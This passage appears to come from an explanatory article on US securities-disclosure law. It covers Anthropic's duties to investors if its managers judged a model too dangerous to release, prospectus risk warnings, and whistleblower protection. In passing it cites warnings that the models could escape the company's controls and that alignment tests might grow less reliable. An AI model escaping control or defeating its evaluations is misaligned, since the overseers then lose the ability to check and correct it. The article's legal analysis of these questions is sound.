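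A company may keep a material fact private if no rule requires it to disclose it. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court decided that investors cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule over silence alone, but can sue if an omission makes the company's other statements misleading. If Anthropic told investors that it expected to release its next model soon, while its managers privately believed the model was too dangerous to release, the omission could be illegal. If it said nothing about the model, it would have more freedom to keep that belief private.

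The SEC's rules for regular reports also require a company to describe known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on its revenue or profits. Anthropic makes its money by selling access to models, so it would probably have to report a decision by its managers to keep its best models off the market. It would not have to report that a few researchers were worried. The managers would have to explain the likely effect on sales, but could say much less about why the models were dangerous.

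Under the stricter rules for a prospectus, a missing fact matters if the SEC required it or if the text was misleading without it. Courts would judge Anthropic's prospectus as of 18 November, when it took effect. The debates that Mills described had probably begun by then. Anthropic had warned that its models could escape its controls and that its alignment tests might become less reliable, and it could argue that these warnings covered the employees' concerns.

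That argument would be weaker if the danger had already materialised. In a 2021 case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, a federal appeals court in California ruled that describing a risk as only a possibility can mislead investors when the event has already happened. A court might ask whether Anthropic used words such as "could" for failures its staff had already seen in tests. But people who bought at $83 had no loss to recover in early December, when the shares were worth far more. A lawsuit over the prospectus would become much more likely if the price fell below $83.

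OpenAI does not have to file regular public reports while it remains private. Anti-fraud rules still protect investors who buy its shares, including those in its autumn funding round. But OpenAI can give these investors information in confidence, so the public may not see it.

Listing also gives Anthropic's employees a protection that most staff at private companies lack. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a listed company may not punish an employee for reporting suspected securities fraud to a supervisor, a federal regulator or Congress. An Anthropic researcher who believed the company had misled shareholders about an unsafe model could use this law. It might not protect someone who reported only that the model was dangerous, because the report has to concern fraud or a breach of the SEC's rules.
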